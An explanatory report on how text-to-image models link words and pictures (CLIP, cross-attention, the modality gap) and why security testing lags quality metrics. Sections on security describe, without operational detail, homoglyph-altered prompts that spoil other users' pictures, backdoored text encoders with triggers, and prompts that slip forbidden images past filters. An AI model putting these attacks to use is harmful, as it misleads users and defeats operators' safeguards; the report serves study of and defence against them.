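# Security vulnerabilities of text-to-image models and the alignment of text and image representations

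## How a text-to-image system connects words and pictures

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which anyone has been able to download since 2022, Black Forest Labs' FLUX models, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, and the image generators inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its products generate 4 billion new images a week.

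Text-to-image models can draw a cat on request because training has linked their representations of text to their representations of pictures. Both are lists of numbers, called embeddings. Cross-modal alignment is the degree to which a text and a picture with the same meaning get matching embeddings. This alignment is good enough to be useful but far from perfect, and many of the models' security weaknesses arise where it fails and a model draws something other than what a human reader would understand from the prompt.

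### One prompt, from text to picture

An early version of Stable Diffusion makes it easy to follow the steps from a prompt, such as "a cat on a bench", to a picture. CompVis, one of the research groups behind the model, released it publicly as *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, with the files for each part in a separate folder.

The tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "a cat on a bench" becomes five tokens, one for each word, plus a marker at each end.

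Next, the text encoder turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. These numbers also depend on other words in the prompt, so "bench" gets a different embedding here than in "a judge on the bench".

The generator creates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided each time by the text embeddings. It works on a compressed grid with an eighth of the picture's height and width, and a decoder expands the finished grid into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this arrangement in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing power. They trained the generator by adding noise to captioned pictures and having it predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption.

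The release also has a folder for a safety checker, which has no part in the drawing.

### How CLIP learned to match captions with pictures

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for text, one for images) that OpenAI published in 2021. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describes contrastive training, which makes the representations of matching texts and images more similar and those of mismatched texts and images less similar.

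CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images. For a batch of N pairs, it computes one embedding per image and one per caption, then fills an N-by-N grid with the similarity of every image to every caption. Training raises the similarities of the true pairs, which lie on the diagonal, and lowers all the others.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

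$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths ensures that only their directions affect the cosine. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image i and caption j. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is then

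$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the share of image i's total score, across all the captions in the batch, that goes to its own caption. The right-hand fraction is the equivalent share for caption i across all the images. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect these shares.

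Suppose a photograph of a cat on a bench has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of two other captions. At τ = 0.05, the left-hand fraction is e⁶/(e⁶ + 2e²), or about 0.96, which leaves very little room for training to improve it. At τ = 1, the same cosines would give a fraction of only 0.38.

A cosine of 0.30 is far from a perfect match, though, and this results from the method itself. A low loss requires only that each caption match its image clearly better than the other captions in the batch do. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a version of the loss with distances in place of cosines (the two rank pairs in the same order when embeddings have length 1). This loss can come arbitrarily close to zero while matching texts and images stay apart. In practice, CLIP-like models do keep texts and images in separate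 regions, which is known as the modality gap.

The formula also matters for security because no term in it compares two captions directly. Training separates captions only by comparing them with pictures, so if two texts with different meanings are rarely compared with a picture that distinguishes them, training does little to make their embeddings differ.

CLIP's text encoder computes a vector for every token, but its training loss uses only one per caption, taken at the end-of-text marker, as a summary of the whole. Stable Diffusion's generator takes in the full sequence of vectors, which Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1*, a reference page for the model, calls "non-pooled" embeddings. So CLIP's training never directly compared the vector at "cat" with any picture, even though that vector strongly influences how the generator draws the cat. Two prompts with similar summary vectors can still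 produce rather different sequences for the generator, and an experiment that compares only summary vectors can miss this difference.

### Cross-attention, where the text steers the picture

The embeddings enter the generator through an operation called cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues built into its layers. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

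$$Q=\varphi(z_t)\,W_Q,\qquad K=c\,W_K,\qquad V=c\,W_V$$

The variable $z_t$ is the half-finished picture at step t, and $\varphi(z_t)$ is the generator's internal description of it, with one row for each position in the grid. The matrix c holds the text embeddings, one row per token. The generator learned the three W matrices in training, and d is the number of columns in Q and K.

The product $QK^T$ scores every pairing of a picture position and a token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function then turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives each position a blend of the tokens' information in those proportions. For example, "cat" might get most of the weight where an ear is forming, and "bench" might get most of it lower down. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, describes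 the result as a "soft alignment" between parts of the prompt and regions of the picture.

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so every token has at least a slight influence at every position, and nothing in the formula confines a word to the object it names. Any separation between the cat's attributes and the bench's comes from what the generator learned from examples.

Stable Diffusion also amplifies the text. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule as

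$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{c}-\epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the prediction without it, and α a number above 1. This makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. It magnifies a misleading embedding just as readily as a good one.

Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder together with the generator. Stable Diffusion instead used a pretrained CLIP encoder, its second version used an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the later SDXL used two CLIP-type encoders side by side. A flaw in a shared encoder can therefore appear in every image model built on it, and anyone can download the encoder and study it.

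### What has replaced CLIP

Newer systems have largely moved to language models as text encoders. One option is a text-only model, such as those in Google's T5 family. These models learn from far more varied writing than picture captions, which helps with long and complicated prompts. But they are trained without images, so the generator has to learn the entire link between words and images.

The other option is a multimodal language model, which also accepts images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL over a text-only model from the same family: its language and visual representations are already aligned, it has lost little of its language ability, and its image input lets the same system edit pictures.

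These designs still use contrastive training, but not in the part that processes the prompt. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL first give the part that processes images CLIP-style training, then train it together with the language model on questions about pictures. The language model processes the prompt, and it never learned to give a caption and its photograph the same embedding in the way CLIP did. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a training-data filter that scores image-caption pairs with CLIP and drops the poorly matched ones.

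Newer generators also take in text differently. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and place text tokens and image tokens in one sequence. At each layer, every token can use information from every other token. The representation of "bench" therefore changes in response to the picture as it forms, whereas in Stable Diffusion the text embeddings stay fixed.

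*Mamoda2.5* (2026) reports a rare controlled comparison of these choices. Its developers trained four versions of one model from scratch, pairing each of two encoders (umT5, a multilingual relative of T5, and the multimodal Qwen3-VL-8B) with each of two ways of feeding in the text. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what their prompts specify, the scores were:

| Text encoder | Cross-attention | Joint sequence |
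|---|---|---|
| umT5 | 67.30 | 67.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.52 | 68.50 |

The multimodal encoder did worse than the text-only one under cross-attention and beat it by only about half a point in the joint design. These results give little reason to think that a more capable encoder alone improves the match between prompt and picture. The generator must also be able to use the encoder's output.

FLUX.2 follows the same general plan. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a multimodal model from the French company Mistral, with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), coupled to a transformer that turns noise into a picture. According to *Flux2*, Hugging Face's documentation for a software library that runs the model, the generator's text embeddings are by default the Mistral model's internal states from layers 10, 20 and 30, not text that the model writes. The smaller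 klein version instead uses Qwen3, a text-only language model.

| System | Text encoder | How text reaches the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | CLIP | Cross-attention |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, multimodal | Joint sequence |
| FLUX.2 dev (2025) | Mistral-3, multimodal | Joint sequence |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3, text only | Joint sequence |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | Qwen3-VL, multimodal | Joint sequence |

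Some developers build unified models, in which a single system both processes text and generates images. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's ChatGPT Image among the "native" multimodal generators. Outside researchers have only black-box access to these two models, so they can send prompts and see the resulting images but cannot inspect the embeddings. They have white-box access to Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2 dev, which means they can examine and alter the internals.

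The models also change quickly. In July, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced a single architecture that learns from images, video and audio together. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) followed in October with a downloadable version of 5.6 billion parameters, and its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presented a faster model on December 3. Security results on FLUX.2 therefore already apply to an older generation, and those on Stable Diffusion 1 apply to a design that leading developers no longer use.

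### Filters, prompt rewriting and safety training

A hosted service such as ChatGPT adds other software around the model, including safety filters. Li and colleagues group safeguards by where they act. Before the generator, a filter can reject or rewrite a prompt. Inside the model, developers can suppress unwanted concepts, either during generation or through extra training beforehand. After the generator, another filter checks the finished picture and can withhold it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can remove some of these safeguards.

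Many services also rewrite harmless prompts to get better pictures. The rewriter in Qwen-Image-2.0 is a separate language model. Its developers reduced detailed image descriptions to the short, casual requests that people tend to type, then trained the model to turn those requests back into detailed descriptions. They trained it further with rewards for the quality of the resulting pictures. A rewriter like this might expand "a cat on a bench" by adding the time of day, the grain of the wood and the colour of the fur. The text encoder then receives the longer text, so the rewriter may be as responsible as the embeddings for an unexpected picture. According to Li and colleagues, ChatGPT Image uses rewriting for safety as well as quality.

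Safety training is separate from cross-modal alignment, although the literature calls both "alignment". Cross-modal alignment concerns whether the picture matches the words. Safety training teaches a model to behave acceptably, for instance by no longer drawing certain things, and a model could match every prompt without having had any. The two are easy to confuse. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a "preference alignment" stage in which reward models score the system's pictures for beauty, agreement with the prompt, realistic portraits, how well they follow editing instructions and, in edited pictures, how well the parts that should stay unchanged match the original. None of these five rewards measures harm. The safety measure among the training steps is a filter that removes inappropriate images from the data before training begins.

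## What security means for image models, and why research favours quality

Researchers differ on which unexpected pictures count as security problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the word "security" mainly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. They put prompts that confuse an untampered model under "robustness". The survey of attacks and defences by Zhang and colleagues also has a robustness category, but theirs includes mistakes made without an attack, such as giving an object the wrong colour.

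### Robustness failures, unsafe outputs and vulnerabilities

A robustness failure is a wrong picture produced from an ordinary prompt, or from a prompt with a small change that should make no difference. An unsafe output is a picture that breaks the model operator's rules, whatever caused it. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker make the system do something its users or operators rely on it not to do. Identifying a vulnerability therefore requires a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want.

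If someone asks for a man in a red hat and a blue coat and the model makes the hat blue, that is a robustness failure, even though no attacker is involved. The attack survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that Stable Diffusion has trouble attaching properties to the right objects.

Suppose a user asks in plain words for a picture that the service forbids, and gets it. The output is unsafe, but the link between text and image worked, because the text encoder and the generator followed the prompt correctly. If the operator had promised to block such pictures, its filter has failed, and the operator could reasonably call that a security failure as well.

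Suppose an attacker swaps one Latin letter in a prompt for a Cyrillic letter of the same shape, then posts the prompt online for others to copy. People who paste it see "a cat on a bench" but get a picture of something else. This weakness is a vulnerability because the attacker can change the shared text, needs no access to the model's internals, and wants other people's pictures to come out wrong. If someone typed the same letter by accident on a bilingual keyboard, they could get the same wrong picture, but that would only be a robustness failure.

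An attacker who offers a tampered text encoder for download has far more power, because they can change part of the model. The victim may never see anything odd in the prompt. The trustworthiness survey by Zhang and colleagues gives an example of a backdoor in which the model draws a cat instead of a dog when the trigger "T" is present. This is a vulnerability even though the output is safe, and a filter for forbidden content would not catch it.

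### What the usual measures capture

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into an embedding. FID then summarises each set by the mean μ of its embeddings and their covariance Σ, a table of how widely the numbers spread and which of them vary together:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

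The subscripts stand for real and generated pictures, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Blurry pictures tend to shift the mean, while a model that keeps generating the same cat has too little spread. FID therefore combines quality and diversity in one number.

Precision and recall measure quality and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose embeddings fall inside the region that real pictures occupy. Recall is the share of real pictures whose embeddings fall inside the region that generated pictures occupy. In a common version, each region consists of balls centred on the embeddings of the pictures in a set, and each ball extends to that picture's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. A model that drew flawless tabbies but no other cats would have high precision and low recall.

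None of these calculations uses the prompt. If a model drew a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt, in equal numbers, its FID, precision and recall could all stay the same.

CLIPScore does use the prompt. It is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture, usually multiplied by a constant. It is convenient, but sensitive to small changes in the picture. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) used four models to generate pictures from 1,000 captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 26.39 and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 25.76, a gap of only 0.63. They then raised each pixel value in the Stable Diffusion 3 pictures by 1, on a scale that runs to 255. The change was invisible, but it moved a picture's CLIPScore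 by 0.74 on average and by 7.30 in the worst case.

Changes like these may partly cancel out over 1,000 pictures, so a model's average score is steadier than its individual scores. But the average isn't steady enough to rank similar models. When Zhang and Wan changed the random seed, which sets the noise each picture starts from, the bottom two of the four models swapped places.

CLIPScore also inherits CLIP's mistakes. Write t and t′ for the embeddings of two prompts and v for the embedding of a picture, all scaled to length 1. Then

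$$|v\cdot t-v\cdot t'|=|v\cdot(t-t')|\le\|t-t'\|$$

If two prompts have nearly the same CLIP embedding, CLIPScore gives any picture nearly the same score for both. If "a red hat and a blue coat" had nearly the same embedding as "a blue hat and a red coat", CLIPScore could not distinguish the right picture from one with the colours swapped. This is a problem when evaluating Stable Diffusion 1, which also takes its text embeddings from CLIP. If CLIP represents a prompt badly, the model may generate a wrong picture and CLIPScore may still give it a good score. Either error can occur without the other, because the generator receives a vector for every token, while CLIPScore uses only the summary vector.

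Newer automatic metrics distinguish better between models. VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about pictures, and measures the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether a picture matches the prompt. In Zhang and Wan's experiment, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 91.18 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 76.26, and all four models ranked in the same order with every seed. But the invisible pixel change moved one picture's VQAScore by 10.36 points.

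Human preference rankings use people instead of an automatic judge. On sites such as Image Arena, people compare two pictures made from the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI's Images 2.0 took first place within 12 hours of its launch in 2026, with 1,512 points and a lead of 242 over the runner-up. If the points work like chess ratings, that lead would mean winning about 80% of comparisons between the two. These ratings measure which pictures people like, so a copy of the model with a backdoor would do equally well as long as no voter typed the trigger.

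### Why an average misses the attacker's prompt

A benchmark result is normally a mean. For prompts $p_1$ to $p_N$, pictures $I_1$ to $I_N$ and an automatic judge J, Zhang and Wan write a model's score as

$$s_M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(p_i,I_i)$$

Suppose that one prompt in a million makes a model draw a dog instead of a cat. The probability that a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts includes no such prompt is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 99.9%. If it did include one, the model's average score on a scale from 0 to 100 would fall by at most 0.1. Nobody would notice such a drop, because the VQAScore of Stable Diffusion XL varied by 0.86 between the three seeds that Zhang and Wan used.

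An attacker, though, has no reason to pick prompts at random. They can search for the one that fails and then use it every time. What matters to them is a maximum, which the trustworthiness survey by Zhang and colleagues defines as

$$\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\gamma} D\big(\Pr(Y\mid X=x)\,\|\,\Pr(Y\mid X=x')\big)$$

Here x is the original prompt and x′ is an altered prompt whose meaning differs from it by at most a small amount γ. A prompt can produce many pictures, depending on the starting noise, so D measures the difference between the two prompts' probability distributions over pictures. The worst case is the altered prompt that gives the largest D.

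The survey contrasts this with probabilistic robustness, the share of altered prompts that leave the distribution of pictures unchanged, weighted by how likely each alteration is. Suppose "a cat on a bench" has 10,000 equally likely misspellings, of which 9,999 make no difference and one produces a dog. Probabilistic robustness is then 0.9999, so accidental misspellings will rarely affect users. In the worst case the model still draws a dog, and an attacker can cause this by using that one misspelling.

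Neither quantity is easy to measure. People can disagree about how far apart two prompts are in meaning, and a search that finds no bad prompt does not prove that none exists. But taking an average over ordinary prompts involves no search for bad ones.

A model can also have a higher average score without producing the better picture for most prompts. With one seed, PixArt-Sigma had a significantly higher average VQAScore than Stable Diffusion XL, 87.16 against 86.01. But when Zhang and Wan compared the two models prompt by prompt, they found that PixArt-Sigma had the better picture for 49% of prompts and Stable Diffusion XL for 50%.

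### What evaluations covered in 2023

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that researchers once concentrated on quality. It introduces HEIM, a benchmark that tests 26 models on 12 aspects using 62 "scenarios", or sets of prompts. The aspects are the match between picture and prompt, image quality, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, multilinguality and speed.

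Lee and colleagues found that earlier work had not evaluated these models on six of the 12 aspects. Earlier evaluations covered about 34 of the 312 possible pairings of a model with an aspect, or 11%. Existing benchmarks considered only image quality and the match with the prompt, and often relied on automatic measures such as FID and CLIPScore. In HEIM's comparison, automatic scores generally correlated weakly with human ratings, particularly for photorealism and aesthetics, which suggests that these measures were unreliable even for judging quality.

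This supports a claim about quality and prompt-matching better than one about quality and diversity, since none of HEIM's 12 aspects covers how varied a model's pictures are. HEIM also has no aspect for security. The closest is its robustness test, in which Lee and colleagues added typos to MS-COCO captions and measured how much the scores changed, but did not search for the most damaging typo. Their toxicity test measures unsafe outputs by counting the inappropriate pictures a model produces from real users' prompts that were likely to lead to them.

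HEIM covers models available by July 2023, so its grid is out of date. A somewhat later trustworthiness survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 12 benchmarks for how well models do their main job and seven for "non-functional" properties such as fairness and robustness, with three benchmarks on both lists. The gap between the two counts is much smaller than in HEIM's grid, but not all of the seven are about security either.

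### What developers report about new models

OpenAI publishes separate documents about quality and safety. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises sharper details, more natural lighting, richer textures, more reliable editing and up to 50% less waiting. The safety figures for the same release are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, ran them through the whole system, filters included, and had an automatic judge sort the results. It did this for both versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and for the older Images 2.0:

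| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The percentages also depend heavily on the denominator. About three-quarters of Sunburst's attempts ended in a harmless picture, so the filters had nothing to stop. Of the remaining attempts, 1.09/(21.9 + 1.09), or nearly 5%, produced an unsafe picture. The same calculation gives 22% for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

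Some of the test sets also seem to be small. Neither new model produced unsafe pictures in the extremism category, but the published percentages for that category fit a set of as few as 39 prompts. With 39 prompts, a model with a true rate of unsafe pictures of about 7% could still produce none.

A larger limitation, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts, while real attackers can adapt after a refusal. The judge's labels may also contain errors. Still, these are proper tests of unsafe outputs, with published numbers and a comparison with the previous model. The card includes no test of whether a prompt altered by a stranger could give an honest user a dog instead of a cat.

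By contrast, Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-Image-2.0 describes a filter on the training data, but readers can't learn from that description how often the model produces unsafe images. Some of the difference comes from the type of document, since a system card is about safety and a technical report is mostly about how developers built the model.

OpenAI followed Images 2.5 with Images 2.6 in November. The announcement again focused on speed and editing, and also covered animation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new Images 2.6 system card, which covers safety evaluations and safeguards, among other topics. Safety reporting has therefore become a regular part of image releases, at least at OpenAI.

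Other companies disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models, from training data to risks and use. The average was 40.69. Midjourney, the only one whose main product was an image generator, tied with xAI for last place at 14. The researchers had to gather the information on both companies themselves.

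OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36. The index rates each company's flagship model, so we can infer little from Alibaba's score about how well it documents Qwen-Image. Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually publish some evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. The average had been 58 a year earlier, though some of the fall may be due to the index using substantially revised questions in 2025.

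### Why quality gets more attention

A plausible reason research favours quality is that quality metrics need little computing, and there is some evidence for this. A computer can calculate CLIPScore for 1,000 prompts from 1,000 pictures, but testing 100 altered versions of each prompt, with ten pictures per version, would take a million pictures. The amount of computing required has clearly affected research on attacks. The attack survey by Zhang and colleagues describes an early method, ATM, that needed a lot of computing because it judged each candidate prompt by the pictures it produced. Zhuang and colleagues avoided this by comparing prompts in CLIP's embedding space, without generating any pictures during the search. It is harder to establish whether easily computed quality metrics drew people away from security altogether.

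Quality is also easier to define than security. The trustworthiness survey by Zhang and colleagues found just one study that set out to verify a model's robustness with statistical guarantees. It attributes the shortage largely to the difficulty of specifying what a correct result would be. For example, it is hard to specify a single test for backdoors because attackers keep changing their triggers. This explanation is at least as well supported as the more familiar ones.

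Leaderboards attract attention. According to The Next Web, OpenAI and Google had been trading first place on Image Arena by small margins until Images 2.0 took a clear lead. Developers also train for some of the qualities that win votes. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, was trained with a reward for beauty. No study cited here measures whether a laboratory spent less on security to climb a ranking, so that remains conjecture.

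The commercial reward for good pictures is easier to see. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) links the growth of Google's Gemini to Nano Banana, the image model that Google released in August 2025. Gemini had 450 million monthly users that July and 650 million in October. Nano Banana's successor, Nano Banana Pro, went viral in November because it could write clean text inside pictures and draw diagrams that made sense. Other things may have helped Gemini grow over those months, and user numbers don't measure spending on security. Better pictures may also give companies a commercial reason to invest in safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that more realistic pictures could make deepfakes more convincing, which could harm an operator's reputation.

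Attacks go out of date when the models they target are withdrawn or replaced. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, and Images 2.6 came out only eight weeks after Images 2.5. A researcher who spends a year studying a hosted model may find that it no longer exists when the paper appears. This may discourage people from working on security, but that is conjecture. The surveys suggest that researchers instead stick with a model that nobody can withdraw. In the trustworthiness survey, seven of the eight robustness papers and eight of the nine backdoor papers tested Stable Diffusion, and four of the robustness papers tested nothing else. These results are easy to repeat, but they increasingly describe an old design.

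Companies vary in how secretive they are about their filters. An outsider who gets a refusal from a hosted service often can't tell which safeguard caused it, and Midjourney's score of 14 suggests that its documentation would not help much. OpenAI, however, describes its layers of filters in the system card. It also published a separate document on its classifier for child sexual abuse material (OpenAI, 2026), which covers architecture, training data, evaluation and known limitations. Secrecy may partly explain why so much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, where anyone can inspect every part, but open models are also popular because they cost little and researchers are free to alter them.

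### The attack literature that already exists

Researchers have published many attacks, which is an obvious objection to the claim that research favours quality. The trustworthiness survey by Zhang and colleagues lists eight papers on robustness, nine on backdoors, 13 on privacy and 16 on fairness. It left out work that had not been peer reviewed, so more papers existed even at the time. The attack survey by Zhang and colleagues covers enough attacks to classify them by aim, by access to the model and by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences.

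This counts against the claim that researchers ignore security. Neither survey counts the papers on quality, so the proportion of research devoted to each remains uncertain. Only a minority of the security literature concerns problems like the cat that turns into a dog. The attack survey, which covers work up to June 2024, analyses only three attacks that try to change the meaning of an ordinary picture, and just one of them works with black-box access. The other attacks it covers try to get forbidden pictures past safeguards. Most of the attacks and defences it reviews use Stable Diffusion.

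The claim that research favours quality holds for routine measurement, most clearly before HEIM. Benchmarks score models on ordinary prompts, and OpenAI now also tests each major image release for forbidden content. Tests of whether an attacker can spoil someone else's harmless picture appear mainly in separate research papers.

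## Where the shared text and image space fails to match

Contrastive training only requires a caption to match its picture better than the other captions in the batch do, and at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a small lead is enough. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a wrong one. The right caption's share of the score is

$$\frac{e^{0.30/0.01}}{e^{0.30/0.01}+e^{0.20/0.01}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}}\approx 0.99995$$

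Cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 would give the same share, because only the difference of 0.10 matters. Even with 1,000 wrong captions at 0.20, the right caption would get a share of about 0.96. Bringing the pair closer together would therefore do little to improve the training objective.

CLIP can place the word "cat" much nearer to a typical dictionary word than to a photograph of a cat. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The cosine between a picture and its correct class label was usually around 0.25, while the labels had an average cosine of around 0.75 with words from a dictionary. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion's pictures, found the same pattern with whole prompts. Prompts had similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 with each other and far lower similarities with pictures,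 though CLIP could still match pictures to the right class of prompt.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, discovered and named the modality gap, a modality being a type of data such as text or images. They measured it as the vector between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

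Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The gap had a length of 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. Liang and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

The gap between text and image embeddings exists before training starts. A network with random weights maps almost every input to nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, a common image-recognition network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. That direction changes with the random weights, so a text encoder and an image encoder start out far apart. The gap also appears when both encoders process identical data, so it doesn't depend on differences between words and pictures.

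Training doesn't remove the gap between CLIP's text and image embeddings. When Liang and colleagues shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other, the loss went up at temperature 0.01, but at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two small-scale versions of CLIP from scratch. One started normally, with a gap of 1.19, and ended at 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings so that the gap started at only 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75. The starting position and the loss both seem to contribute to the gap.

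### Why training may leave the gap open

Chowers and colleagues proved two theorems about how this could happen. Both assume that training moves the embeddings directly, but real training changes the encoders' weights, and each change moves many embeddings at once.

One theorem shows that, at the start of training, the cluster of captions and the cluster of pictures each flatten along the line that joins them. It assumes that both clusters are tight and that the distance between them is much larger than their width. Chowers and colleagues checked this assumption on 50 random initializations of CLIP. The clusters flatten because a caption slightly nearer to the pictures than the other captions are gets more than an equal share of every picture's score, so the loss pushes it back. A caption on the far side gets less than an equal share, so the loss draws it forward.

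The other theorem starts from clusters that are already flat. It assumes that along some direction every picture has the same coordinate a and every caption the same coordinate b. It also assumes that the scores are balanced from then on, which means that no caption takes more than its fair share of the pictures' scores, and no picture more than its fair share of the captions'. The force on caption i in that direction is then proportional to

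$$(a-b)-(a-b)\sum_{k}\frac{Q_{ki}+Q'_{ki}}{2}=(a-b)-(a-b)=0$$

$Q_{ki}$ is the share of picture k's score that goes to caption i, and $Q'_{ki}$ is the share of caption i's score that goes to picture k. Under the balance assumption, both add up to 1 over all the pictures, so the pull from the caption's own picture exactly cancels the push from the whole batch. Training therefore doesn't close the distance between a and b, but it continues to align the pairs in all other directions. At the end, the same vector separates every caption from its picture, and it is at right angles to the differences among captions and among pictures.

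In the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, the scores were roughly balanced late in training but not at the start. In the trained models they tested, the gap was very nearly perpendicular to both sets of embeddings.

### How a harmless gap becomes harmful under noise

Suppose a system has to choose between a right caption $y_1$ and a wrong caption $y_2$ for a picture x. Write h for the length of the gap, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the squared distances from the picture to each caption with the gap left out. Since the gap is at right angles to everything else, Pythagoras' theorem gives

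$$\|x-y_1\|^2=p_1+h^2,\qquad \|x-y_2\|^2=p_2+h^2$$

The difference between them is $p_2-p_1$ for any $h$. A larger gap therefore makes both captions more distant without changing which is closer, so accuracy stays the same.

Now suppose that every coordinate of each caption's embedding has a small random error with standard deviation σ. To first order, an error $\epsilon_i$ changes the squared distance by $-2\epsilon_i\cdot(x-y_i)$. The size of this change depends on the full distance, gap included. Adding the variances for the two captions gives $4\sigma^2(p_1+p_2+2h^2)$, so the probability that the wrong caption comes out closer is about

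$$P(\text{flip})\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{p_2-p_1}{2\sigma\sqrt{p_1+p_2+2h^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With squared distances of 0.10 and 0.20 and errors of 0.05 per coordinate, the number in brackets is −1.83 when there is no gap, and the answer flips about 3% of the time. A gap of 0.8 raises the number to −0.80 and the flip rate to about 21%.

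This example has only two captions, a gap at exactly right angles, and independent, normally distributed errors. It also leaves out the squared length of the errors, which matters in CLIP's 512-coordinate space because the squared lengths differ at random between the two captions by enough to change many answers. Including them gives flip rates of roughly 21% without the gap and 28% with it. The gap still raises the flip rate, but by much less than the first-order figures suggest.

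### Closing the gap after training

Chowers and colleagues repair a trained model without retraining it, by moving one set of embeddings, usually the captions, towards the average of the other. They first remove any part of the gap vector that lies along directions in which the captions differ, so the shift can't change which caption is nearest.

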